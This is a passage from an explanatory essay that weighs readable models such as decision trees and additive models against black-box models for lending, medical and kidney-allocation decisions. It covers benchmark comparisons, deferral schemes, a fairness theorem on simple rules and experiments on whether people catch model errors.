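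The tie with COMPAS is strong evidence against paying for it but weaker evidence that complexity never helps. Experts designed COMPAS using surveys, rather than using a standard learning algorithm to tune it to predict arrests. Rudin adds that COMPAS doesn't seem to depend heavily on criminal history, which two of the three rules use. The tie therefore doesn't show that the rules would match a good tree ensemble. Better evidence for that comes from other research she cites, in which readable and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate for several definitions of reoffending.

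### What one percentage point means

If a tree is right 82% of the time and a black box 83%, the tree makes 1,800 mistakes per 10,000 decisions and the black box makes 1,700, so choosing the tree means 100 more mistakes.

A tree that makes 100 more mistakes than a black box can change the decisions for far more than 100 people. It might be wrong about 500 people whom the black box gets right, and right about 400 whom the black box gets wrong. The kind of mistake matters too. Refusing loans to 100 more people who would have repaid harms those applicants, while lending to 100 more people who default loses the bank money. In a hospital, the extra mistakes could be 100 missed cancers or 100 unnecessary scans.

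A one-point difference in accuracy may also be due to chance in which cases were tested. If a model gets 82% of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy could easily be about 2.4 points higher or lower. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is still about 0.75 points.

A model whose AUC is 0.01 lower than another's ranks 100 more pairs in the wrong order out of 10,000, where each pair is one person who defaulted and one who repaid. How many decisions this changes depends on where the bank sets its cutoff for approving loans.

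Rudin argues that people who give up the extra point of accuracy for a readable model may gain more than they lose, because they can use the model to find mistakes in the data, as the engineers did in New York. This benefit depends on someone reading the model. A bank that installs a tree and never looks at it again makes the 100 extra mistakes without finding any errors in its data.

### Single trees across many datasets

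Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared black boxes with readable models, including trees, short lists of rules and small linear models. They used nearly 100 classification datasets, including ones about pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. INSEAD Knowledge reports that on almost 70% of the datasets, a readable model could replace the black box with no loss of accuracy. The researchers advise companies to build the simple model first and keep the black box only if it is clearly better.

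This supports Rudin's view that ties are common, but it also means that a black box won on about 30 datasets. For single trees, the losses can be large. *XNNTab* (2025) tests decision trees, logistic regression (a linear model for yes/no outcomes) and XGBoost on seven datasets. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The scores are F1 averaged over all the possible outcomes. The single tree lost to XGBoost on every dataset, by 1.5 points on one, 19 on another and 7 on average.

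Part of such a gap may come from choosing the wrong readable model. On one of the seven datasets, logistic regression scored 70.1 and the tree 64.5, while XGBoost scored 71.6. On another, the tree scored 93.2 and logistic regression 35.8. Trying both and keeping the better one would have reduced the average gap from 7 points to 6. Searching for a better tree might also help, since van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees score one to two points higher than CART trees of the same depth. Neither remedy would close the 19-point gap on the worst dataset.

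*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but includes no black boxes. On the 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes, most methods did about equally well. On the other 137, where the task was to predict a number such as a price, trees of up to depth six were in the weakest group. A tree predicts the same number for every case at a leaf, so it can only approximate a steady rise with a staircase, and a tree of depth six has at most 64 steps. Trees did especially badly when the true relationship was close to a straight line.

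In this comparison, GOSDT's trees were much smaller than greedy ones but slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to learn. They may still be a good choice for someone who wants to read the tree.

### Additive models

The best method overall in that comparison was the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, which Microsoft Research developed. An EBM is an additive model, which means that it gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

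score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's features, and each f is a curve that can rise, fall or level off. In an invented example, the starting value is −0.5. An applicant's missed payment adds 0.8, her low savings add 0.6, and her income subtracts 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The standard formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total, turns this into a default risk of about 65%.

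*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how an EBM learns its curves. For each feature in turn, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using only that feature, and it repeats this cycle many times. It then adds curves for some pairs of features and averages several models trained on different samples. An EBM contains many small trees, but the reader doesn't have to follow them because all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve.

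A doctor can look at an EBM's curve for age and object that risk shouldn't fall after 80. But to check one decision by hand, she has to read a value from every curve, and there may be dozens, which takes much longer than using a tree with four questions.

EBMs performed about as well as black-box models in their makers' own benchmarks. In the figures that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, the EBM had an AUC of 0.928 for predicting income and XGBoost had 0.927. Both had 0.981 on card fraud, and on heart disease the EBM had 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on the heart data themselves, it reached only 0.887, below the 0.895 listed for logistic regression.

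They also show how people can use the freedom a large Rashomon set gives them. In the income model, sex was the fourth most important feature. They retrained the model with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex dropped to tenth place, and the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928.

A larger test is less favourable to EBMs. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. It ranked models by Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. With thorough tuning and several versions of each model combined, LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, scored 1532, the EBM 1292 and linear models 919. By the Elo formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and the EBM would beat a linear model on about 90%. With default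 settings, the EBM and LightGBM were almost level, at 1202 and 1206.

Elo ratings count wins, however narrow. The results for individual datasets show how much the size of the gap varies:

| Task | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best model type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Customers leaving a company (AUC) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
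| Airline passengers' satisfaction (AUC) | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing (error) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Activity of drug-like molecules (error) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On credit card default, the decision most like the bank's, the EBM is almost as accurate as the best black box. Moving from a linear model to an EBM improves accuracy ten times as much as moving from an EBM to that black box, which fits Rudin's complaint that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. On wing noise, the EBM's error is nearly twice that of the best model. A wing's shape and the airflow almost entirely determine the noise it makes, so the argument that readable models can match black boxes when outcomes are partly random doesn't apply there.

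The molecule data have about 1,000 features, whose effects may depend on one another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate. An additive model can express the earlier fraud rule about two addresses by including a curve for that pair of features. But if fraud depended on whether an odd number of ten facts were true, no sum of curves for single features and pairs would help, and a tree would need 1,024 leaves.

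### Newer black boxes

In 2018, the strongest alternatives to readable models for tabular data were boosted trees. Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. These are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Given a table of past cases with their outcomes, the network predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training, but people can't follow how it does this.

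Where a single tree was already less accurate than boosted trees, tabular foundation models have, on average, widened the gap between it and the best black box. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets and XGBoost 0.828. The developers' own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), gives their strongest version a lead of more than 200 Elo points on TabArena over every model outside the TabPFN family, which means winning about three times out of four.

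The averages cover very different datasets, though. On a set of German credit records in TabArena, an earlier version of TabPFN had an AUC of 0.792 and the EBM had 0.787. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, both had 0.924. The large difference was again on wing noise, where TabPFN's error was 1.07 and the EBM's was 1.94.

Newer models don't always do better on medical data either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 was ahead on four, by no more than 0.016. It scored lower than XGBoost on two large collections of intensive-care records, with 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

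Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. The average gains are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim, but the credit results are close to what she would expect. Her research group now describes the limits more carefully. Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, write that single trees match black boxes mainly on noisy data and that a gap remains elsewhere. They propose a model that is readable for most cases and passes on the rest.

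The fourth premise holds up well for noisy decisions about people if "readable" includes additive models. It is weaker if the model has to be a single small tree, and a bank should measure the loss of accuracy on its own records before accepting it.

### Images, sound and language

No one disputes that readable models are much less accurate than black boxes on images, sound and language. INSEAD Knowledge lists face detection, medical images and tools like ChatGPT among the cases where a black box may be the only feasible option. These tasks lack the individually meaningful features that help readable models on tables. They also have little of the noise that helps them there, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

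A small black-and-white photograph of a chair, 200 by 200 pixels, is a list of 40,000 brightness values. A decision tree over pixels has to test conditions such as whether the pixel in row 112, column 64 is brighter than 0.5. If the photographer moves the camera slightly or dims the lights, thousands of brightness values change, even though the photograph still shows the same chair. The tree would need separate branches for the chair in each position and under each level of light.

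A tree that tests one pixel at a time would also run out of examples. Each question splits the photographs that reach it into two groups. With a million training photographs and even splits, 20 questions leave about one photograph at each leaf, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Even a tree this large tests only 20 of the 40,000 pixels in any one photograph. A neural network can combine all of them. The usual kind for images also applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the picture, so what it learns about a chair leg in one corner also works in another.

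Recorded speech has the same problem, since a delay of a hundredth of a second shifts every value in the recording. Text is easier to classify when a few words are enough, so counting words like "free" and "bargain" can catch some spam. It is much harder when meaning depends on word order and context. A tree can also only return answers already stored at its leaves, so one with 1,000 leaves can give at most 1,000 different replies.

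A tree over pixels wouldn't be readable even if it were accurate. A person could follow its 20 questions but couldn't say why the brightness of the pixel at row 112, column 64 should count for or against a chair. Trees can work with images only if something else first turns the pixels into meaningful features. VIPER's Pong tree, for example, received the positions of the ball and paddle instead of the screen's pixels. In a game, a few lines of code can supply these positions. For an X-ray, a radiologist or a neural network has to supply a feature such as "there is a shadow on the left lung." If a network supplies it, people can read what the tree does with the shadow but not how the network found it.

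## How far "as white-box as possible" goes

A bank may measure the loss on its own records and find that its best tree is a few points less accurate than its best black box. The proposal then tells the bank to keep its AI "as white-box as possible", which can mean at least three things:

1. Choose the most readable model that reaches a fixed accuracy.
2. Choose the most accurate model below a fixed size.
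3. Give as many people as possible a readable decision, as long as the system as a whole stays accurate enough.

### Three readings, three choices

Suppose the bank has built four models:

| Model | Leaves to read | Accuracy | Applicants who get a readable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Larger tree | 20 | 84% | 100% |
| Small tree that passes some cases to a black box | 8, plus the black box | 87% | 75% |
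| Black box | Too many to read | 88% | 0% |

Under the first reading, a bank that requires 83% accuracy chooses the larger tree. Under the second, a bank that allows at most ten leaves and no black box chooses the small tree. Under the third, a bank that wants to stay within one point of the black box chooses the mixed model.

Each choice depends on a number that "as white-box as possible" doesn't specify. Under the first reading, a bank that demands 88% accuracy can install the black box and still say that no more readable model meets its requirement. Under the second, the bank can never use a black box, but it would keep the small tree even if the black box were right 99% of the time. Without an accuracy requirement, a single leaf that refuses everyone would satisfy the third reading. The λ penalty replaces fixed limits with a penalty for each leaf, but somebody still has to choose λ.

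Rudin's idea of a law against black boxes where a readable model performs equally well fits the first reading. The requirement in this case is the black box's accuracy. Michie and Johnston's "human window" is closer to the second reading, and several systems from 2026 follow the third.

### Leaves that defer

The third reading needs a way to decide which cases the readable model should handle. Passing the others to another model or a person is called deferral. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, let each leaf of a tree either give an answer or defer to a black box. With a price c for each deferred case, a leaf defers if

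black box's mistakes + c × number of cases at the leaf < tree's mistakes

In the borrower tree, the leaf for incomes below $30,000 misclassifies 12 of its 40 borrowers. Suppose a black box would misclassify 6 of them. If the penalty c for each deferred case is 0.1, the total for deferring is 6 + (40 × 0.1) = 10, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. If c is 0.2, the total is 14, so the tree classifies these borrowers itself. The path to a deferring leaf is still readable, so an applicant can at least find out why her case went to the black box.

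A bank might prefer to cap deferrals, say at 30% of cases, but there may be no penalty c per deferral that selects the best tree under that cap. Suppose that, per 100 cases, one tree defers none and makes 20 mistakes, another defers 30 and makes 16, and a third defers 50 and makes 10. The second tree is the best under the cap. It beats the first only if c is below 4/30 (about 0.13) and beats the third only if c is above 6/20 (0.3), so no value of c selects it. In the experiments by Schwartz and colleagues, though, choosing by penalty or by cap made little difference.

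They compared three ways of building these trees. The simplest takes a finished CART tree and converts some of its leaves to deferring ones. Another changes how CART picks its questions to account for the black box from the start. The third searches exhaustively. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over all levels of deferral, and the three methods' average scores on 15 datasets all fell between 84.8 and 85.4. The exhaustive search did better on three logic puzzles that greedy methods fail on, but it ran out of memory on the two largest datasets.

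A theorem helps explain why the simplest method does so well. If the black box is equally accurate for every kind of case, and CART has found the best tree, conversion adds at most R(1 − 2R) to the lowest achievable error rate, where R is the tree's error rate without deferral. This limit is 8 percentage points for a tree that is wrong 10% of the time, and it never exceeds 12.5 points for any tree. The limit is loose, but it means a bank with a good CART tree may gain little from a cleverer method.

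Schwartz and colleagues also tried deferral on photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first identified 112 features that people can understand. In the standard design, a second network with about 60,000 weights uses these features to name the species. They replaced the second network with a tree of depth eight that could defer to a black box working directly from the pixels. The tree named the species in 57% of cases and deferred the rest, and the whole system was as accurate as the standard design. The network that identifies the features is still a black box.

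### Chains of small trees

A case that one small tree can't handle may still be within reach of another. Heile and colleagues build chains called Multistage Defer Trees:

1. Train a black box on all the cases, then a tree whose leaves either answer or defer to it.
2. Give the deferred cases full weight and the others less weight, depending on how far their features are from those of the deferred cases.
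3. Train a new black box and a new tree with these weights. The new tree takes over the cases that the previous one deferred.
4. Repeat until no cases are left, the number stops falling, or the chain reaches its maximum length, which was six trees in the experiments. A final black box decides whatever remains.

The weight of a case outside the deferred group is (1 − μ)(1 + distance)^(−γ), where μ and γ are settings. With μ at 0.2 and γ at 2, a case at distance 1 counts one-fifth as much as a deferred case. Keeping these cases in the training data makes the later models less likely to learn chance patterns in a small group.

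A second tree takes the cases from all the deferring leaves together, so one question can sort cases from several leaves. Adding branches to the first tree wouldn't achieve this. If that tree is already optimal, branching below a deferring leaf adds leaves that outweigh the reduction in deferrals.

Heile and colleagues tested the chains on 25 datasets, with XGBoost as the black box. These results are for chains that could defer at most 25% of cases:

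| Task | Single tree | Chain | XGBoost | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
| Credit card default | 82.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 67.3% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 12% |

On the first three tasks, the chain recovers most or all of the accuracy that a single tree loses, and about four in five cases still get a readable decision. On the credit and reoffending tasks, the single tree was already within half a point of XGBoost, so a bank or court would gain nothing by deferring. When the chains deferred about 40% of cases, they came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets.

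### Deferring when the evidence is uncertain

A readable model can also defer because its own evidence is too weak, whether or not a black box would do better. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which are never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. If they expect many refusals, they can skip ahead to place the kidney before it deteriorates, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over.

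The system, called the Arbitrator, estimates the chance p that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to skipping ahead needlessly. Keeping the normal order is then better when 1 − p is less than 0.5p, that is, when p is above two-thirds.

Two readable models, a CART tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest, assess each kidney. Each gives a 99% confidence interval for p and recommends an action only if the whole interval is above or below two-thirds. The Arbitrator follows a recommendation if both models make it or if the other model makes none. It defers if the recommendations conflict or if neither model makes one. For one group of fairly good kidneys with some scarring, the tree's interval ran from 49% to 71% and no rule applied, so the Arbitrator deferred.

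Pollack and colleagues trained the models on about 100,000 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others. Both models recommended the same action for 79.4% of the test kidneys, and only one made a recommendation for another 14.2%. Readable rules therefore decided 93.5% of the cases, allowing for rounding. XGBoost decided the remaining 6.5%, in place of the human experts who could review those cases in practice.

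The average cost per kidney was 0.143, which is 9.1% more than the 0.131 for XGBoost alone. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from kidneys where only one model was sure. Where both were sure and agreed, the readable rules were right 84.9% of the time and XGBoost 85.3%. These figures measure agreement with what happened to past kidneys, which may not be what should have happened.

An AI agent checked the 113 rules behind the Arbitrator's decisions against medical research and flagged eight for possible reversal. Six of the eight skip ahead when a kidney has a recent injury, although newer studies suggest that such kidneys can last as well as others. Pollack and colleagues call this audit exploratory, and physicians would still have to judge the rules.

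### Who gets the black box

Deferral gives most people a readable decision but leaves the rest without one, and they could be the people who most need to challenge a decision. In the borrower example with c at 0.1, the bank would keep readable decisions for everyone who earns at least $30,000 and send everyone who earns less to the black box.

Errors are also more common among the deferred cases. For a single deferring tree with no further stages, Heile and colleagues report an error rate of 26% for the home-equity loan applicants the tree decided on and 36% for those it deferred. For phishing websites, the rates were 0.7% and 12%. Further stages reduce the number of deferred cases, but the decisions on those that remain are no easier to read. On the COMPAS data, even a compressed version of XGBoost evaluates about 800 tree questions for each remaining defendant, and it is right only 63%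 of the time.

The kidney results are more mixed. XGBoost was right on 70% of the deferred kidneys, compared with 85% of those where both readable models agreed. The Arbitrator deferred most often on kidneys of middling quality, where a coordinator would probably also find the choice difficult. But some of the hardest cases were not deferred. Accuracy was lowest where only the tree was sure, and there the tree's decision was right 57% of the time, compared with 66% for XGBoost.

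Tree-based systems do not defer every hard case. If the tree and the black box both get 40% of some group wrong, deferring gains nothing, so the tree handles that group itself. It defers the cases where a more complicated pattern predicts better. For the people in those cases, accuracy and readability do conflict, and a chain of trees shrinks this group but does not eliminate it.

The penalty for deferral partly determines who is in that group. Both tree-based methods apply the same penalty to each deferred case in a group, whatever is at stake. A bank could set a higher penalty for deferring applicants it is likely to refuse, since they have the most use for a reason, and accept some loss of accuracy. It could also send deferred cases to a loan officer, as Pollack and colleagues intend for kidneys.

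### Why a simple rule can be unfair

People who get a readable decision can lose from simplicity too. A small tree treats everyone at a leaf alike, so it ignores strengths that it doesn't ask about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions this makes a rule both less efficient and less equitable than it could be. They assume that:

- Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, but only their features determine their true value to the bank, such as their chance of repaying. Two people with the same features have the same value.
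- The higher the value, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one, relative to its numbers at lower values.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants don't have the same average value by coincidence.
- A simple rule groups people by fixing some features and ignoring the others, as a tree's leaves do. Everyone in a group gets its average value, and at least one group mixes people of different values.

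The bank lends to the highest-valued groups first. Efficiency is the average value of the people who get loans, and equity is the share of them who are disadvantaged. According to the theorem, for every simple rule, another rule is at least as good on both measures however many loans the bank makes, and better on both for some number of loans.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

| Income | Savings | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
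|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 95% | 240 | 60 |
| High | No | 75% | 120 | 60 |
| Low | Yes | 60% | 80 | 80 |
| Low | No | 40% | 60 | 300 |

A tree that asks only about income puts 480 people at its high-income leaf, with an average repayment chance of 87.5%. If the bank makes 300 loans, it has to pick among them at random. It could do better by first lending to the 60 disadvantaged applicants who have both a high income and savings, and then picking at random from the other high earners:

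| Rule for 300 loans | Average chance of repaying | Share of loans to disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 87.5% | 25% |
| Disadvantaged high earners with savings first, then other high earners | 88.1% | 31% |
| Income and savings, ignoring group | 95% | 20% |

The second rule is better than the first on both measures because it moves forward disadvantaged people whose values are above the leaf's average. The general proof uses a similar move for any simple rule, though sometimes it moves back advantaged people with below-average values instead. Most of the proof shows that such a move always exists, even when the tree has already separated the two groups.

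The theorem does not imply that every more complex rule is fairer. The third rule uses all the relevant features and is much more efficient than the income-only tree, but it gives fewer loans to the disadvantaged group. A bank that replaced its tree with an accurate black box might get a similar result.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership. If the bank knows everyone's income and savings, knowing their group doesn't help it predict repayment. If it knows only income, group does help, because fewer disadvantaged high earners have savings. They repay 85% of the time, compared with 88.3% for advantaged high earners. The simple rule thus gives the bank a reason to discriminate that it didn't have before. As a real parallel, they cite a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in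 callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race as a substitute for the missing answer.

A strict size limit can make this worse. Suppose applicants qualify if they have at least two of three strengths, and each strength is present in 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group. Suppose also that the groups are equally large and the tree is limited to one question. If it selects everyone with a particular strength, 91% of those selected qualify. If it selects everyone in the advantaged group, 97% do. The most accurate one-question tree would therefore use group membership, the only one of these facts that has no bearing on whether a person qualifies.

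### Replies to the theorem

One objection is that the improved rule may be illegal. In the loan example, it favours disadvantaged applicants over advantaged ones with identical features, which the law often forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups could instead reflect geography or schooling, which many institutions already consider, and that lawmakers need to know the drawbacks of such prohibitions. In some cases the improved rule must also treat identical people in the same group differently, for example by lottery, which would be hard to defend to those who lose.

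The theorem also gives no minimum size for the improvement. Parts of the proof move only a tiny fraction of applicants, so a bank might adopt a more complicated rule and gain almost nothing. The theorem compares rules using each applicant's true value, which a real bank has to estimate from limited and noisy records. A complex rule that is better in theory may be worse when the bank has to learn it from data.

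The assumption about disadvantage also matters, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average value in one group isn't enough. In their counterexample, the disadvantaged group has a lower average but more of the very best applicants, and a simple rule that ignores one of two features can't be improved on both measures.

The theorem's definition of "simple" is narrower than "readable". It covers trees and rules that drop some features, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether the result extends to linear models, such as points scores. The improved rule for the 300 loans is easy to read: lend first to disadvantaged applicants with high incomes and savings, then to other high earners. It falls outside their definition only because its second group combines people who don't share a single set of fixed features. A bank that wanted both fairness and readability could search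 for rules like this one, and consider equity as well as accuracy when deciding how small the model should be.

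## Whether readable decisions keep people in control

A bank that has chosen a readable model, and accepted what it costs in accuracy, still needs to know what control it has gained. The second premise of the white-box argument is that people control a decision only if they can read how the model reaches it. "Control" here covers at least five abilities:

- predicting what the system will do with a case
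- noticing when it is wrong
- correcting it, in one case or for good
- contesting a decision from outside
- stopping the system

The premise is that being able to read a model is necessary for controlling it, but not sufficient. An experiment in which people read a model and still miss its mistakes therefore doesn't refute the premise. It does weaken the proposal, because there is little point in giving up accuracy for readability that people can't use.

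### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence for reading models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

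Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatic patients were at lower risk matched the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

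The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma as a feature, but they had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, and the networks would recommend sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression, despite its lower AUC. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the weight for asthma and change it.

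Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model of the same kind as the EBM on one of the project's datasets. It had 56 curves and charts, and its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients got more care and got it earlier. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

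The rules from the 1990s had revealed the asthma problem but not the chest pain problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on the same work, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned both. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned from the same records. A short list of rules is easy to check partly because it leaves so much out. Those omissions are acceptable if the hospital uses the list itself to make decisions, but not if it uses the list as evidence that a network is safe.

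Experts can repair an additive model by deleting a curve or redrawing it by hand. Suppose a patient's total score is −2.2, which means a risk of about 10%, and asthma contributes −0.4 to that score. Deleting the asthma term raises the score to −1.8 and the risk to 14%. Redrawing the term so that asthma adds 0.4 raises the risk to 20%. Experts can't tell which figure is right by reading the model, and the records contain little evidence either way because hospitals rarely left patients with asthma without intensive care.

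The model also doesn't contain the reason for the pattern. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users (2024)* makes the general point that inspecting a readable model doesn't explain why it looks as it does. To explain this pattern, someone had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics. Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care. It needs repair only before a hospital uses it to choose their treatment.

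The pneumonia case is strong evidence that reading a model helps people notice and correct its errors, at least when the model is of moderate size and experts study it before anyone uses it. Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk. A reader who looked only at those terms could easily miss a pattern like the asthma one.

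### Spotting mistakes one case at a time

Unlike those experts, a loan officer or a judge encounters the model while deciding a case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps people in this position. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

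Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. The researchers varied whether people could see the model's formula and whether it used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and with few exceptions the same predictions, so any differences had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

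In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers made up the last apartment, a strange one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, which was far too high, because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

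People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box, although they would have done better to follow it. On the strange apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price less than people with a black box. The published statistics imply an average difference of roughly $37,000. That is small next to a price of $1.5 million, but the case for white-box AI depends on the opposite result. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same pattern.

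Seeing the formula helped people predict the model's output but made them slightly worse at noticing its worst mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd mix of rooms. People who had correctly worked out the inflated prediction may also have anchored on it.

The other two experiments suggest ways to avoid the problem. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse at correcting it than those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage came back, but it essentially disappeared among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank could have loan officers make a provisional decision before they see the model's, and it could flag unusual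 applicants.

The participants were members of the public using a linear formula, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ for experts or decision trees. A tree's path contains fewer numbers than an eight-feature formula, so it may be less distracting. But it also leaves out every fact the tree doesn't use, possibly including the one that makes a case unusual.

The researchers found their strange apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. So although the formula distracted people in the middle of a task, it was useful to people who had time to think about where it would fail.

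### Later experiments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared being able to read a model with being able to change its predictions. In the preregistered study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals with either an additive model whose curves they could see or a black box. Some could adjust the model's predictions, while the rest had to accept them all or predict without the model.

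| Condition | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Could not adjust its predictions | 51% |
| Could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles | 74% |
| Black box | 60% |
| Could see the curves | 64% |

Being able to adjust the predictions made a clear difference, but the effect of seeing the curves could easily be due to chance. The curves' effect on accuracy could also easily be due to chance. People who saw the curves were off by an average of 109 bicycles, and those who didn't were off by 116. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

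People who can correct a model also don't necessarily correct it well. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. People who could change its predictions freely were off by 100, and people who could not change them, including those who chose to work alone, were off by 128. The ability to adjust predictions helped mainly by giving people access to a model that was usually better than they were. Still, 68 people did better than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

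Being able to read a model can also make people trust it too little. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues found that employees accepted fewer of an algorithm's recommendations when they could see how it worked. According to MIT Sloan, such employees may overestimate how well they understand the algorithm. Someone who can follow every step of a model may still not know whether their objection to it is sound.

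Some faults are almost invisible to anyone who handles cases one by one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and the rest from one designed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases. The experiment did not test readable models. But discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, and an officer who sees one acceptable-looking refusal at a time has little chance of noticing it. Someone who reads the whole tree might find the question that causes it, as the auditor does in the bank example.

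### Laws that put an official in charge

Many governments rely on officials to catch an algorithm's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for this. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can get around the restriction by having someone approve the output without looking at it. Another 14 emphasise that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm.

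Green finds that officials use this freedom badly. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges have often kept defendants in jail when an algorithm recommended release. They have also often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

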